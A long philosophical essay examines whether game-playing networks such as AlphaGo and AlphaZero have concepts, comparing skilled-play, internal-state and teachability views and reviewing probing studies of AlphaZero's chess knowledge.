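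The network could not have stored its training examples the way Thompson's table stores positions. Recording one of 361 points for each of 28 million positions takes about 240 million bits, even without recording which position each move belongs to. The weights, at 32 bits each, total about 125 million bits. A more efficient code could shorten the list only by exploiting regularities in how people play, and a system that does this is no longer just looking up moves. Networks can still memorise, as AlphaGo's first value network partly did, but the later version judged new positions almost as well as those it was trained on.

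Block could fairly object that his argument was not about what anyone can build. If a table the size of the universe would play identically but lack the concept, then having the concept can't just be playing well. I think defenders of the view have to concede this. The view is more defensible as a claim about evidence, that any system small enough to exist needs something more general than a table to play this well in so many new positions. But the size of a system's memory is a fact about its internals, so even this version doesn't rest on play alone.

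The count also doesn't show what the network uses to generalise. Van Emden and Vellino describe how a programmer could shrink Thompson's table by grouping the positions that call for the same move and finding features they share. A network under similar pressure to compress might learn the concept "dead group", or it might learn thousands of local patterns that usually give the same answer. Ordinary games may never reveal which it has learned, so the defeats of KataGo, a later Go program, in unusual positions matter to this view.

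### Does AlphaGo play Go?

In *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, Lyre (2019) denies that Deep Blue played chess, arguing that it merely searched a "look-up tree" using rules from human experts. That is unfair to Deep Blue, which worked out positions that nobody had stored. Lyre finds Block's look-up objection much less plausible against AlphaGo, because AlphaGo learned for itself. But he still asks whether its symbols mean anything to it, a doubt that better play could not remove.

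This is the problem of semantic grounding, or how symbols inside a system come to be about things in the world. Someone who tried to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would only get from one meaningless sign to another. Lyre gives the example of an earlier DeepMind program that mastered the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a racket to knock down a wall. The program had access to the ball and the wall only as patterns of pixels.

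Lyre himself supplies most of the answer for Go. The word "tree" refers to something outside language, and grammar doesn't determine what. A chess knight, however, gets its meaning from what the rules allow it to do, and Go stones likewise stand for nothing outside the game. A program that handles stones correctly in every situation therefore isn't missing anything they refer to. The term "dead group" doesn't refer to anything outside the game either, because a group is dead by virtue of how play could continue.

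Lyre treats behaviour as necessary but not sufficient for intelligence, and thinks that researchers must be able to open the black box at least in part. He also discusses Wittgenstein's idea that rules exist only within a public practice. AlphaGo takes part in that practice only in a very limited sense, since people set up the game, placed its stones on the board and cared who won.

On the skilled-play view, there is therefore a good case that AlphaGo has concepts used within Go, such as that of a dead group. It is more doubtful that AlphaGo has the concept of Go itself. By Ryle's own standard, someone who knows what Go is should be able to do many things that AlphaGo cannot, such as recognise a game in progress, notice when someone cheats, and tell Go from other games played with the same stones.

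## The view that a concept is an internal state that guides play

Thompson's chess table and Block's imagined conversation machine suggest that it matters how a system arrives at its moves. A middle position requires more than skilled play but doesn't require the system to put its concepts into words. On this view, a network has the concept of a dead group if some state inside it carries the information that a group is dead and causes the moves that depend on that fact. The state doesn't need a name, and nobody has to be able to learn anything from it.

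On this view, it is the rest of the network that must be able to extract the knowledge. If later layers can pick up the information that a group is dead and use it, the network has the concept, even if no researcher ever finds the internal state that carries it. Researchers' findings are only evidence of whether the network has the concept.

### One cause behind many responses

The philosopher Martin Davies worked out a precise version of this idea in 1990, for the much smaller neural networks of the time. He wanted an account that falls between two familiar ways of knowing a rule, both described in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025). A program knows a rule explicitly if its code or database contains the rule and the program looks it up. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour matches the rule, which is a very weak condition. A network that tells cats from dogs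 may conform both to the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and to the rule that slit pupils do. Testing the network on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils could show which rule its behaviour matches, but not why it behaves that way.

Davies called the intermediate case tacit knowledge, and set three conditions for it:

1. The system's inputs and outputs represent something. In Go they stand for positions and moves.
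2. Wherever a rule covers many pairs of input and output, a single mechanism inside the system produces all of them. Davies called this causal systematicity.
3. The inputs that fall under the rule share some physical property that sets this mechanism going.

The conditions also answer an objection that W. V. Quine raised against Noam Chomsky, who held that speakers tacitly know the rules of their grammar. Many sets of rules fit the same speech, so Quine asked how anyone could tell which one guides the speaker. Davies holds that the right set is the one that matches the pattern of causes inside the system, which experiments can reveal.

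### Two networks that notice the same danger

A Go group with only one liberty left is in danger, because the opponent can capture it on the next move. Imagine two small networks, Hub and Patchwork, that have learned to handle ten shapes of such groups, such as a lone stone in the corner or two stones side by side in the centre. For each shape, both networks raise the probability of a move on the last liberty, lower their estimate of the owner's chances, and lower the probability of moves that rely on the group for support. Their responses therefore match in all 30 cases, three for each shape.

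In Hub, all ten shapes switch on the same internal state, which produces the three responses. Patchwork has a separate detector for each shape, and each detector has its own connections to the three responses.

Both networks conform to the rule that a group with one liberty is in danger, but only Hub has tacit knowledge of it, because a single cause in Hub produces everything the rule covers. In Patchwork, the rule is an observer's summary of ten separate facts.

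Nobody could discover this from games that contain only these ten shapes. Reading the activations would not be enough either. A probe (a simple model trained to predict something from a network's activations) could predict from either network whether a group has one liberty, since in Patchwork it would only need to check whether any detector is on. To tell the networks apart, a researcher has to intervene, changing something inside them and seeing which responses change.

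| | Hub | Patchwork |
|---|---|---|
| Connections from internal states to responses | 3 | 30 |
| Responses lost if a researcher switches off one state | 30 | 3 |
| Responses lost if a researcher cuts one of these connections | 10 | 1 |

The researcher must also check that the rest of the network's play stays the same. Unplugging the computer would stop all 30 responses too.

The difference would affect learning. If Hub learned a fourth consequence of having one liberty, a single new connection would cover all ten shapes, whereas Patchwork would have to learn it once for each shape. The difference also matters to anyone who relies on tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that of two models with identical behaviour, one may use features that keep working in new situations while the other uses shortcuts that don't.

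### Davies's doubt about neural networks

Davies denied that neural networks of this general type could have tacit knowledge, because he thought they failed his third condition. The activations that represent "coffee" differ slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases share no single pattern that could trigger the same mechanism. If he was right, AlphaGo Zero has no more tacit knowledge of Go than a look-up table would. But unlike a look-up table, it can evaluate positions it has never encountered, which is a good reason to suspect that the condition is too strict.

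Budding proposes a looser requirement, under which inputs with similar meanings need only produce similar activations and therefore go through the same process. Language models have a layer that helps by giving words with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. AlphaGo's networks instead apply the same small filters at every point on the board, so an arrangement of stones produces much the same early activations wherever it occurs. Experiments would be needed to show whether different shapes with one liberty also lead to a shared state.

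Budding's main evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 looked for the place where a language model stores a fact. They disrupted its activations until it could no longer complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in", then restored them bit by bit until "Paris" came back. This pointed to certain middle layers. They then altered weights there so that the model would place the tower in another city. The model gave the new answer to differently worded questions too, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. Budding argues that we should expect this if a single cause produces all the model's answers about where the tower is.

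Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to other wordings, and some affected unrelated facts. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so the method may not reliably show where the fact is stored. The experiment is also an easier case than Go, because the edit acted on the model's processing of the name "Eiffel Tower", which a question about the tower will normally contain. The ten shapes share no such label, so a single state that covered them all would be more impressive.

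Even then, tacit knowledge of a rule might not amount to having a concept. Budding describes this worry but leaves the question open. A speaker can tacitly know a rule of grammar without having the concepts needed to state it, and may be able to use that knowledge only to form sentences, whereas a belief can serve many purposes. By the same reasoning, a state that only triggered one kind of move would be a poor candidate for a concept, even if it met all of Davies's conditions.

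### Why information is not enough

A simpler view would drop the demand that the state cause anything, and say that a network has a concept if it contains the right information. Flint (2021), in *The accumulation of knowledge*, explains what is wrong with this. In this series of posts, he asks what it would mean, physically, for knowledge to build up in one region of a closed system. One candidate is mutual information, which measures how much the state of the region reveals about the state of its surroundings:

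I(region; surroundings) = H(region) + H(surroundings) − H(both together)

H is entropy, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a state. If a group is equally likely to be alive or dead, one question is enough to find out which, and an activation that always indicates the correct status carries one bit of information about it.

Flint imagines a computer with a camera that searches a shipping container for an object and records where it is. The mutual information between the computer and the container goes up, as it should. But light from the object also makes tiny changes to the surface of the computer's metal case, which in principle carry a great deal of information about where the object is, yet it would be odd to say that the case knows. Flint's other counterexample is a rock, which would be a perfect map of itself because everything has perfect information about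 itself. He concludes that knowledge requires information that is also useful and accessible.

Go provides an even simpler counterexample. The rules and the stones on the board determine whether a group is dead, so if information were enough for having a concept, a photograph of the board would have the concept of a dead group. A good network also puts this information in a form that the rest of the network can use.

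Flint then tries counting only information held in what he calls a digital abstraction layer, such as a computer's memory, whose changes we can follow without knowing the physical details underneath. This excludes the metal case. But it implies that replacing a recording with a model derived from it always reduces knowledge, which he finds strange. For example, the weights of AlphaGo's policy network take up less space than a bare list of the human moves it learned from, but only the network can play Go.

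Information can also count as knowledge when it is not affecting behaviour at the moment. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, a later post in the series, Flint rejects a definition that would exclude it. While two players fight in one corner, a dead group in another may have no influence on the next move, but a good player still knows that it is dead. So the middle position should require only that the state would change the network's moves or evaluations in positions where the group matters, which interventions can test.

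### Stand-ins for concepts

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) agrees that networks develop internal states that function like concepts, but he hesitates to call them concepts. His standard for having a concept is fairly modest and based on research on animals.

Part of this view comes from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, who holds that an animal has concepts only if it can recombine its representations. A dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat seems to represent the other dog separately from its role. The animal must also be able to represent things that are not in front of it. Newen and Bartels add that concepts come in small networks. They base this on a parrot named Alex, who could say whether two unfamiliar objects had the same colour or the same shape. In their view, a creature with the concept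 of red must also represent a contrasting colour and at least two contrasting properties of another kind, such as shapes, that it can combine with the colours.

For Go, this would mean that a network must distinguish dead from living groups and Black's groups from White's, and represent all four combinations. That requirement seems reasonable and testable. Camp's second requirement is harder to apply because AlphaGo's network evaluates only the position it receives as input, but the search gives it many positions that are not on the board.

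Boge calls the states he finds in networks functional concept proxies. A state is such a proxy, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the causal role a concept would play in those tasks but fails to do so in at least one task outside the set. A person who votes for an absent colleague at a meeting is a proxy in this sense, since they do the colleague's voting but not the rest of the colleague's job.

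Boge is cautious partly because of an experiment on a network that generates pictures. When researchers switched off the units associated with trees, the trees disappeared from the pictures. But other units produced meaningless marks, such as greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms. Boge argues that if smudges mean as much to the network as beds do, then probably nothing means anything to it, and it has only learned which pixels tend to occur together.

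This argument is weak because the network could have some units that produce smudges and still treat smudges and beds differently. People with migraines see shimmering zigzags across a bedroom, and nobody concludes from this that they lack the concept of a bed.

Boge's point about flexibility is more convincing. A student who has barely heard of epigenetics can keep connecting the idea to new facts for years, whereas a network's training usually serves one fixed objective. Training connected whatever state AlphaGo has for dead groups only to things that helped predict moves and winners. But this seems to show that AlphaGo's concept would be narrow, like that of a player who had never thought about anything except winning at Go. On Boge's definition, the state would be a mere proxy only if it failed at some task where a concept would succeed, and defeats in unusual positions might be such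 failures.

### Success through features people cannot see

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from the people around it. Researchers use the name for networks that succeed by relying on an accidental feature of their data. Budding describes a network that recognised pictures of horses by a watermark that happened to be on all the horse pictures in its training data.

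Boge is more worried about the opposite case, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans Problem, where a network succeeds by picking up a feature that really matters but that people have no concept for and may be unable to notice. His main scientific example is AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, two thirds of its predictions were as accurate as laboratory measurements. A staff member at the protein-folding game Foldit had written that an earlier version improved prediction without directly improving anyone's understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

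Whatever made the position after move 37 score well could be a similar case in Go. If a single internal state registered it and would have guided play in other positions too, the middle view implies that AlphaGo had a concept that its opponents and makers lacked. Boge would say only that AlphaGo had a proxy, but he thinks a proxy is enough for a machine to outsmart us.

### Does an automatic door have concepts?

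If any internal state that carries information and causes behaviour is a concept, concepts are very common. One of Boge's reviewers asked whether an automatic door with an electric eye would have a proxy for "person". Boge answered that it presumably would, but only because its designers had built the proxy in, while neural networks can develop proxies by themselves.

That difference matters for Boge's question of what makes neural networks special in science, but it doesn't make concepts any harder to have. A player who was taught what a dead group is has the concept just as much as one who worked it out alone. The automatic door even comes close to meeting Davies's conditions, since people of every height and in every kind of clothing trigger the same sensor state, which opens the door.

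A better reply is that the door's state does only one thing. The door cannot combine "person" with "arriving" or "leaving", or contrast a person with anything except the absence of one. Hub does slightly better because its state has three different consequences, but it has no contrasting state for groups with two liberties. In a strong player, a state for dead groups would have to combine with information about the group's owner, size and position, and would affect both the estimate of territory and the choice of moves. This is close to Brandom's demand that a concept have consequences, but it doesn't require them to be reasons in a conversation. It also makes having a concept a matter of degree, with no sharp line between the door and the player.

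### Who decides which states count

In their review of interpretability research, Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that is identifiable across different contexts. Some concepts correspond to familiar categories such as dogs or the colour red. Others may exist only in a machine and have no natural description in human language, so the review does not require a concept to be understandable to people. Barez and colleagues add that researchers have mostly studied the understandable ones.

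This definition fits the middle position well, except that it doesn't require a concept to cause anything. The review includes this requirement when it discusses how to show that a single neuron stands for blue. The neuron should respond to blue and little else, and changing it should shift the model's output towards or away from blue.

The definition also doesn't say who must be able to identify the concept. If people must, the definition again requires concepts to be readable. Budding faces the same difficulty, and accepts that whether a structure in a network has a meaningful description depends partly on the concepts of the person describing it. For example, a specialist may be able to describe a structure that nobody else could.

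Suppose a researcher finds a state that is active for every group with one liberty and for groups with two liberties that are caught in a ladder. The state might represent "one liberty left", with errors in the ladder cases, or "about to be captured", with no errors. If the network treats both kinds of group as lost, the second description predicts its play better. The label depends partly on the researcher, but what activates the state and what the state changes do not. So a network can have a concept whatever anyone calls it, but whether it has the human concept of a dead group depends on how closely its state matches that concept.

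Deciding what counts as a single state is harder. If a researcher treated Patchwork's ten detectors as one large state and switched them all off, all 30 responses would stop, just as in Hub. Researchers can easily do this without realising it, because they often look for concept vectors, which are directions in activation space, and the sum of ten detectors is such a direction. The networks would still differ in how easily they can be changed, because removing one response for all ten shapes requires cutting one connection in Hub but ten in Patchwork.

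Real networks spread information over many units, and most of them probably fall between these two. Davies thought that ascribing tacit knowledge to such a network could be only approximately true. Researchers can measure how far a change made for one shape carries over to the others, but the middle position has no threshold at which a set of habits becomes a concept.

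## The view that a concept must be teachable to people

According to the last of the four views, something is a concept only if people can learn it from the machine and use it to play better. This rules out concepts that nobody ever discovers, which AlphaGo could have if a concept were just an internal state that guides play.

This view goes back to Donald Michie, the Edinburgh researcher who reported how two masters failed to beat Thompson's chess table. Michie had studied learning machines since the early 1960s, when he worked on MENACE, a system that learned noughts and crosses. He was more interested in building programs whose knowledge people could check and adopt than in defining concepts. He complained that Thompson's table had "no conceptual interface".

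### The human window

A program can play an ending perfectly by remembering a lot, by calculating a lot, or by doing some of each. Van Emden and Vellino compare four programs for king and queen against king and rook:

| What the program stores | What it works out during play | Can a person see why its moves are good? | Can a person play this way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best move in each of about 4 million positions | Nothing | No | Yes, with a printed copy |
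| A move for each type of position | The type of position | Yes, if the types make sense to a player | Yes |
| A short-term goal for each type of position | The type of position and how to reach the goal | Yes | Yes |
| Only the rules of chess | Every line of play to the end | Yes | No |

Michie's "human window" is the range of programs that people can both understand and carry out. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes it as the right balance between storage and computation for human understanding. A person can use a full chess table of 4 million entries only by looking things up, since nobody could memorise it. Players could instead work towards short-term goals, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board.

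AlphaGo's policy network is too big for a person to memorise and too slow to calculate by hand. It applies nearly all of its 3.9 million weights at each of the board's 361 points, so evaluating one position takes roughly 1.4 billion multiplications. A person doing one multiplication per second would need about 45 years. Nobody can learn the network as it stands, but people might be able to learn some of its knowledge in another form, just as a few rules and goals can replace the chess table.

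### Three criteria for machine learning

In 1988 Michie proposed three criteria for learning programs, each including the one before. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) gives them as follows:

- **Weak:** the program's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- **Strong:** it also provides what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as rules.
- **Ultra-strong:** it also gets people to understand what it has learned, so that they perform better than people who study only the training data.

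*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, concludes that AlphaGo, like most of modern machine learning, meets only the weak criterion. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues explain why the field neglected the other two. Accuracy was easier to measure than comprehensibility, so definitions of machine learning from the 1990s tended to mention only accuracy, which favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones.

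The comparison with people who study only the data is essential, because people can learn from things that have no concepts, as astronomers learned from the planets. A professional who improves by studying AlphaGo's games may have worked out the ideas independently from those games. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, the machine has to contribute something that the examples alone do not.

The demand for symbolic form is harder to justify as a test of concepts. Michie (1985) reports in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* that experts can state less of what they know as the skill becomes more complex, and that they train apprentices mostly with carefully ordered examples. A Go master who taught this way would fail the strong criterion, and therefore the ultra-strong one, however much the pupils improved. In AlphaGo's case, it makes more sense to ask only whether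 people improve.

### Rules that a chess master could not read

Symbolic form doesn't guarantee understanding either. Ross Quinlan, a computer scientist from Sydney, worked on the chess ending of king and rook against king and knight. The task was to decide whether the side with the rook can force checkmate or the capture of the knight on its second move. Chess masters take up to half a minute over such a position and occasionally get it wrong.

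Quinlan described the positions by 49 attributes, and his program ID3 built a decision tree from 715 examples in 34 seconds. A decision tree is a series of tests in which each result determines the next test. This one contained 84 tests and ran five times faster than the best program Quinlan could write by hand. But a chess master who looked at the tree found it "completely opaque", Michie reports, although every step in it was explicit. The tree was also tiny compared with AlphaGo's networks.

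In *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, an Edinburgh thesis, Shapiro (1983) found a way to produce rules that people could read. A chess expert divided the problem into smaller ones, and divided those again where necessary. For each small problem, the expert supplied examples and ID3 built a small decision tree from them. Each tree's answer served as a single attribute in the tree above it.

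Shapiro tried this on two chess endings: king and pawn against king, and king and pawn against king and rook with the pawn one step from promotion. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, supplied examples for the harder ending. The solution had nine small trees on four levels, with questions that a chess player would recognise, such as whether White can safely capture the rook. It classified every position correctly, although players of international master standard found the task difficult. The program could also produce comments on its decisions, and the thesis includes a tutorial manual for the ending.

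The trees were easier to read because of the way the expert had divided up the problem. Greater accuracy was not the reason, since Shapiro also produced 50 error-free unstructured trees for the harder ending. In effect, the expert supplied the main concepts and the computer worked out how they fitted together. This approach would not help with move 37, because no expert had the missing concept.

Experts can, however, end up preferring a machine's rules to their own. In the 1970s a group at the University of Illinois used a computer to derive rules for diagnosing 19 soybean diseases from 307 cases. On 376 new cases, the machine's rules made one mistake, while rules written with the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen were right 83% of the time. Jacobsen raised the accuracy of his rules to 93%, then adopted the machine's rules as reference material. The machine may have taught him something, but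 Michie reports no test of whether his diagnoses improved when he worked without its rules.

### Roycroft and the two bishops

Michie also wanted to cover subjects in which no expert had adequate concepts. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) call these "ultra-complex domains" and suggest studying them through chess endings, which would take few resources. One candidate was king and two bishops against king and knight, for which Thompson provided a complete table.

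The pupil was John Roycroft, whom Michie and Hayes-Michie describe as the world's foremost endgame scholar. He studied the ending, and the researchers later tested him. They concluded that he could not master all of it but had achieved "at least partial mastery".

The experiment had only one pupil, so it provides little evidence about what people in general can learn. It does suggest that a table can hold every answer about an ending that even a leading expert cannot fully master.

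Roycroft's partial mastery is awkward for the teachability view if it came from studying the table's moves. Michie thought such tables contain no concepts, so Roycroft would have formed his own concepts from something that had none. A system could then lack a concept even though people can learn from it, which is another reason to compare taught pupils with people who have only the examples.

The group then moved to a harder ending, king and two bishops against king and queen, with about 100 million positions. They sent 13 grandmasters one of the longest winning lines and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to make their comments public. Michie and Hayes-Michie suspected that the complexity had awed the others, but they may have had other reasons for not replying.

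No expert could divide up an ending like this, so the machine would have to do it. Stephen Muggleton, a member of the group, wrote two programs, DUCE and CIGOL, that invented intermediate concepts. He later helped run the first experiments on whether people could learn what such programs had found.

### Teaching people to win a simple game

According to *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020), Muggleton's team measured understanding by defining the comprehensibility of a rule for a group of people as the average accuracy with which they classify new examples after studying the rule briefly and without seeing it again. In the team's experiment, participants could not learn a certain relational concept from examples alone, but could apply the definition the program had found. This was therefore a case of ultra-strong learning,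 though for a classification task and not for a game.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues tested game strategies in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), using a program that learned to win at noughts and crosses and stored its strategy as logical rules. The researchers translated these rules into English with some manual adjustments, so the teaching was not fully automatic.

Three experiments with ordinary noughts and crosses, on London undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and online workers, showed no consistent effect. Most of the adults already played well, and the information overwhelmed the younger pupils. The team therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming one of nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Few people notice that every move corresponds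 to one in noughts and crosses.

Participants first chose moves in 15 positions. They could win five of these in one of their own moves, five in two and five in three. In training, everyone learned what a pair is (two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty) and saw the correct answers to nine questions. Half also received explanations in words and pictures. Everyone then chose moves in the same 15 positions, rotated or reflected.

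The main results come from 58 online workers with middling scores on the first test, 29 in each group:

| Positions | Strategy in the explanation | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Make the winning move | No clear difference |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs and leave the opponent none | Higher scores (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | A longer rule that leads to a win in two | Lower scores (p = 0.005) |

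A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect. After a standard correction for testing three kinds of position, the harm is still statistically significant but the benefit is not. A smaller sample of students showed no clear effect, but the comparison included only nine of them, two without explanations and seven with them.

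Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a version of Michie's window that has two limits. One concerns how long a rule people can learn. If learners search through all the rules they could build from the available parts, the number of possible rules with n clauses is

mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here m is the number of templates for a clause, p the number of basic ideas, and j the largest number of conditions in a clause. In the experiment m was 4 and both p and j were 2, so each additional clause multiplied the number of possible rules by 32. There are about a thousand possible rules with two clauses, a million with four, and 34 billion with seven. Based on how participants described their strategies, the researchers put the limit at two clauses for the online workers and four for the students. The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses.

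The other limit is that an explanation helps only if applying it takes less mental work than solving the position from the basic rules of the game. Counting pairs saves work when a win is two moves away, but the rule "make the winning move" saves none.

This account fits the results, but the researchers estimated the limits from the same participants whose results they wanted to explain. They also acknowledge that the groups varied greatly in size. A new experiment would require setting the limits in advance and then predicting which rules help and which do harm.

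The participants' explanations suggest that some of what they knew was tacit. Nobody gave a good description of the strategy for winning in three moves, although 48% to 74% of the moves they were trying to explain were correct, depending on the group.

Later work has tried to improve the teaching. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* considers teaching concepts in sequence, so that pupils can build on what they have already learned and have fewer possible rules to search through. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tried to use language models, which can put a rule into fluent English, to teach people a strategy for active learning (choosing which information to ask for next). It reports in its subtitle that the models' explanations "do not yet suffice".

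### Whose understanding counts?

These experiments measure whether a particular group of people understands a particular explanation, which is a problem for defining concepts by teachability. Ai and colleagues estimate that students could learn a three-clause rule and online workers could not, but it would be strange to say that the rule expresses a concept only for the students. Nobody doubts that "dead group" is a concept in Go, although two-year-olds cannot learn it.

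A defender could choose a better standard, such as what the strongest human players can learn with good teaching and plenty of time. Even then, whether AlphaGo has a concept would depend on facts about people. If a drug doubled everyone's memory, AlphaGo might gain concepts without any change to its weights. If the standard were any possible pupil with unlimited time, every program would meet it, including Thompson's table.

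A lesson can fail even when there is something to teach, because the explanation was poor or the pupil needed to learn something else first. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes ultra-strong learning as a central goal for AI systems that do science, and accepts that different scientists may need different explanations. It says that if such a system discovered a principle and explained it successfully, the explanation would be important evidence that the system had found more than an "uninterpretable correlation".

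That is a more defensible use of teaching. When people taught by a machine outperform people who had the same examples, the machine has probably found something that applies beyond those examples. A limit on human memory may be the most likely explanation if the teaching gives no such advantage.

### The operators at the steel mill

Defenders of the view may reply that this misses Michie's point, which was about what society needs from machines. His example was a mill at the Dutch steel company Hoogovens in the 1970s. Hot slabs passed through a series of rollers that each had to run faster than the one before, and an error could stop the whole line at great expense.

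Van Emden and Vellino describe what happened when the company put a computer in charge and kept the human operators to supervise it. The operators could not understand what the line was doing, so they were tempted to intervene when the computer was working well. Once they had learned to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when they were needed. Michie had the same worry about air-traffic control, nuclear power stations and systems that warn of nuclear attack. On this argument, knowledge that nobody can check or use has little value to a society that depends on it.

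The argument is strong where people have to supervise a machine. A good record on past cases may justify trusting it in similar ones, as with the soybean rules, but the mill's operators had to recognise when something was about to go wrong, and a list of past successes would not have helped them do that. They needed some idea of what the computer's actions were meant to achieve, in terms they could compare with what they saw.

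But even at the mill, the computer's knowledge had some value without being teachable, because the computer could control the rollers more accurately than the operators. People can also check some results without understanding how a machine reached them, for instance by comparing a predicted protein shape with a laboratory measurement. The steel mill example gives society a good reason to want teachable concepts, but no reason to deny that a machine can have concepts that can't be taught.

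For AlphaGo, a fair test would take two groups of Go players of equal strength and give both the same AlphaGo games to study. One group would also receive whatever researchers could extract from the network about why the moves were good. If that group then played better than the other in new positions, the extracted material would have taught its players something that the games alone did not. Researchers would first have to find a candidate concept in the network, as they did with AlphaZero before a later study in which grandmasters tried to learn from it.

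## Whether recognisable concepts can be found in the networks, and whether they are used

Looking for concepts inside a network can test the internal-state view, which AlphaGo's games alone could not do. On that view, a strong network has no concepts if nothing inside it corresponds to any feature of the game, or if the states that do correspond make no difference to its moves. Someone who thinks skilled play is enough for having concepts could ignore such a result.

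Most of this research concerns chess, partly because programmers had already written exact definitions of many chess concepts into earlier programs.

### Reading a concept with a probe

A probe predicts some fact about a position from the activations of one layer. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a player still has both bishops, a linear probe has the form

g(**z**) = σ(**w** · **z** + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

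Here **z** is the list of activations, **w** is a list of the probe's weights, not the network's, and b is a constant. The product **w** · **z** is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as a probability. For concepts that come in degrees, such as how safe a king is, researchers leave σ out.

Suppose a layer has only three activations, and training has given the probe **w** = (4, −2, 0) and b = −1. A position that produces the activations (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) gives 3.6 − 0.4 + 0 − 1 = 2.2. Since σ(2.2) is 0.90, the probe's answer is a fairly strong yes. A position that produces (0.1, 0.6, 0.8) gives −1.8, and σ(−1.8) is 0.14, so the answer is no. **w** is also a concept vector, because it gives the direction in which the activations shift as the answer changes from no to yes.

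Researchers fit the probe on some positions and score it on others. For yes-or-no concepts with equal numbers of each answer, a common score is twice the accuracy minus one, so that guessing earns 0 and 90% accuracy earns 0.8. For concepts that come in degrees the usual score is

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

If the true values in three positions are 1, 2 and 3 and the probe predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the squared errors add up to 0.5. The squared differences between the true values and their average add up to 2, so r² is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75.

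A probe's good score is weak evidence by itself that the network has learned a concept. The pieces on the board already determine whether a player has both bishops, so that information is present in the network's input. A probe with thousands of weights can also learn patterns itself. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on a control task, where it should do badly. If it does nearly as well there, the probe or the data could explain its original score, which is then not evidence of what the network has learned.

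Linear probes are deliberately weak, which limits how much they can compute themselves. Like a linear probe, each layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives. So if a probe can extract a concept from one layer, the next layer could too.

### What AlphaZero's network contains

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, applies the same kind of self-play training to chess, Go and shogi, without any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in its chess network. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program that scores positions with handwritten formulas for features such as material, king safety and threats. They defined another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and the bishop pair.

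The team trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on another 30,000. Since each layer has 16,384 activations, they penalised the probes for using many of them. They repeated this for all 20 layers and for versions of the network saved during a million steps of training. For comparison, they trained probes on the raw input, on the network before any training, and on random numbers in place of a concept. The probes for random numbers scored zero everywhere. For many concepts, the probes on the raw input and the untrained network also scored low, so training had made these concepts easier to read.

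Many concepts stayed hard to read until about step 32,000 and then improved quickly. Within the trained network, scores usually rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. An earlier and longer version of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), describes several different patterns:

| Concept | What the probes found in the trained network |
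|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall score | r² above 0.75 after ten layers |
| The opponent threatens mate in one move | Accuracy rises through all the layers |
| Stockfish's score for threats | Readable in early layers, much less so in later ones |
| One player's piece count | Readable everywhere, including the raw input |
| Pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop | Hard to read in every layer |

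The comparison with the input matters because some concepts, such as the piece count, can be read directly from the input, so a perfect score for them doesn't show that the network has learned anything. Most of the concepts that the team could not find concerned pawns, but the network may still have them. There are usually many pawns on the board, and a probe restricted to a few activations may be unable to combine information spread over many squares.

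The team also tried to use Stockfish's concepts to predict the network's forecast of the result. Material mattered from about step 2,000, while king safety, threats and mobility became important only from about step 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, studied games between versions of the program from different stages of training before he saw any of the other results. He thought that the version from step 16,000 had a crude understanding of material, and that the one from step 64,000 differed from its predecessor mainly in its grasp of king safety. It is reassuring that his assessment put material and king safety in much the same order as the analysis based on Stockfish's formulas.

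The team also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 cases where it favoured White too much, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search will complete the exchange before applying the formula. AlphaZero's network has more need to account for the capture. Its closest counterpart to Stockfish's score therefore seems to be a slightly different concept, adapted to a different program.

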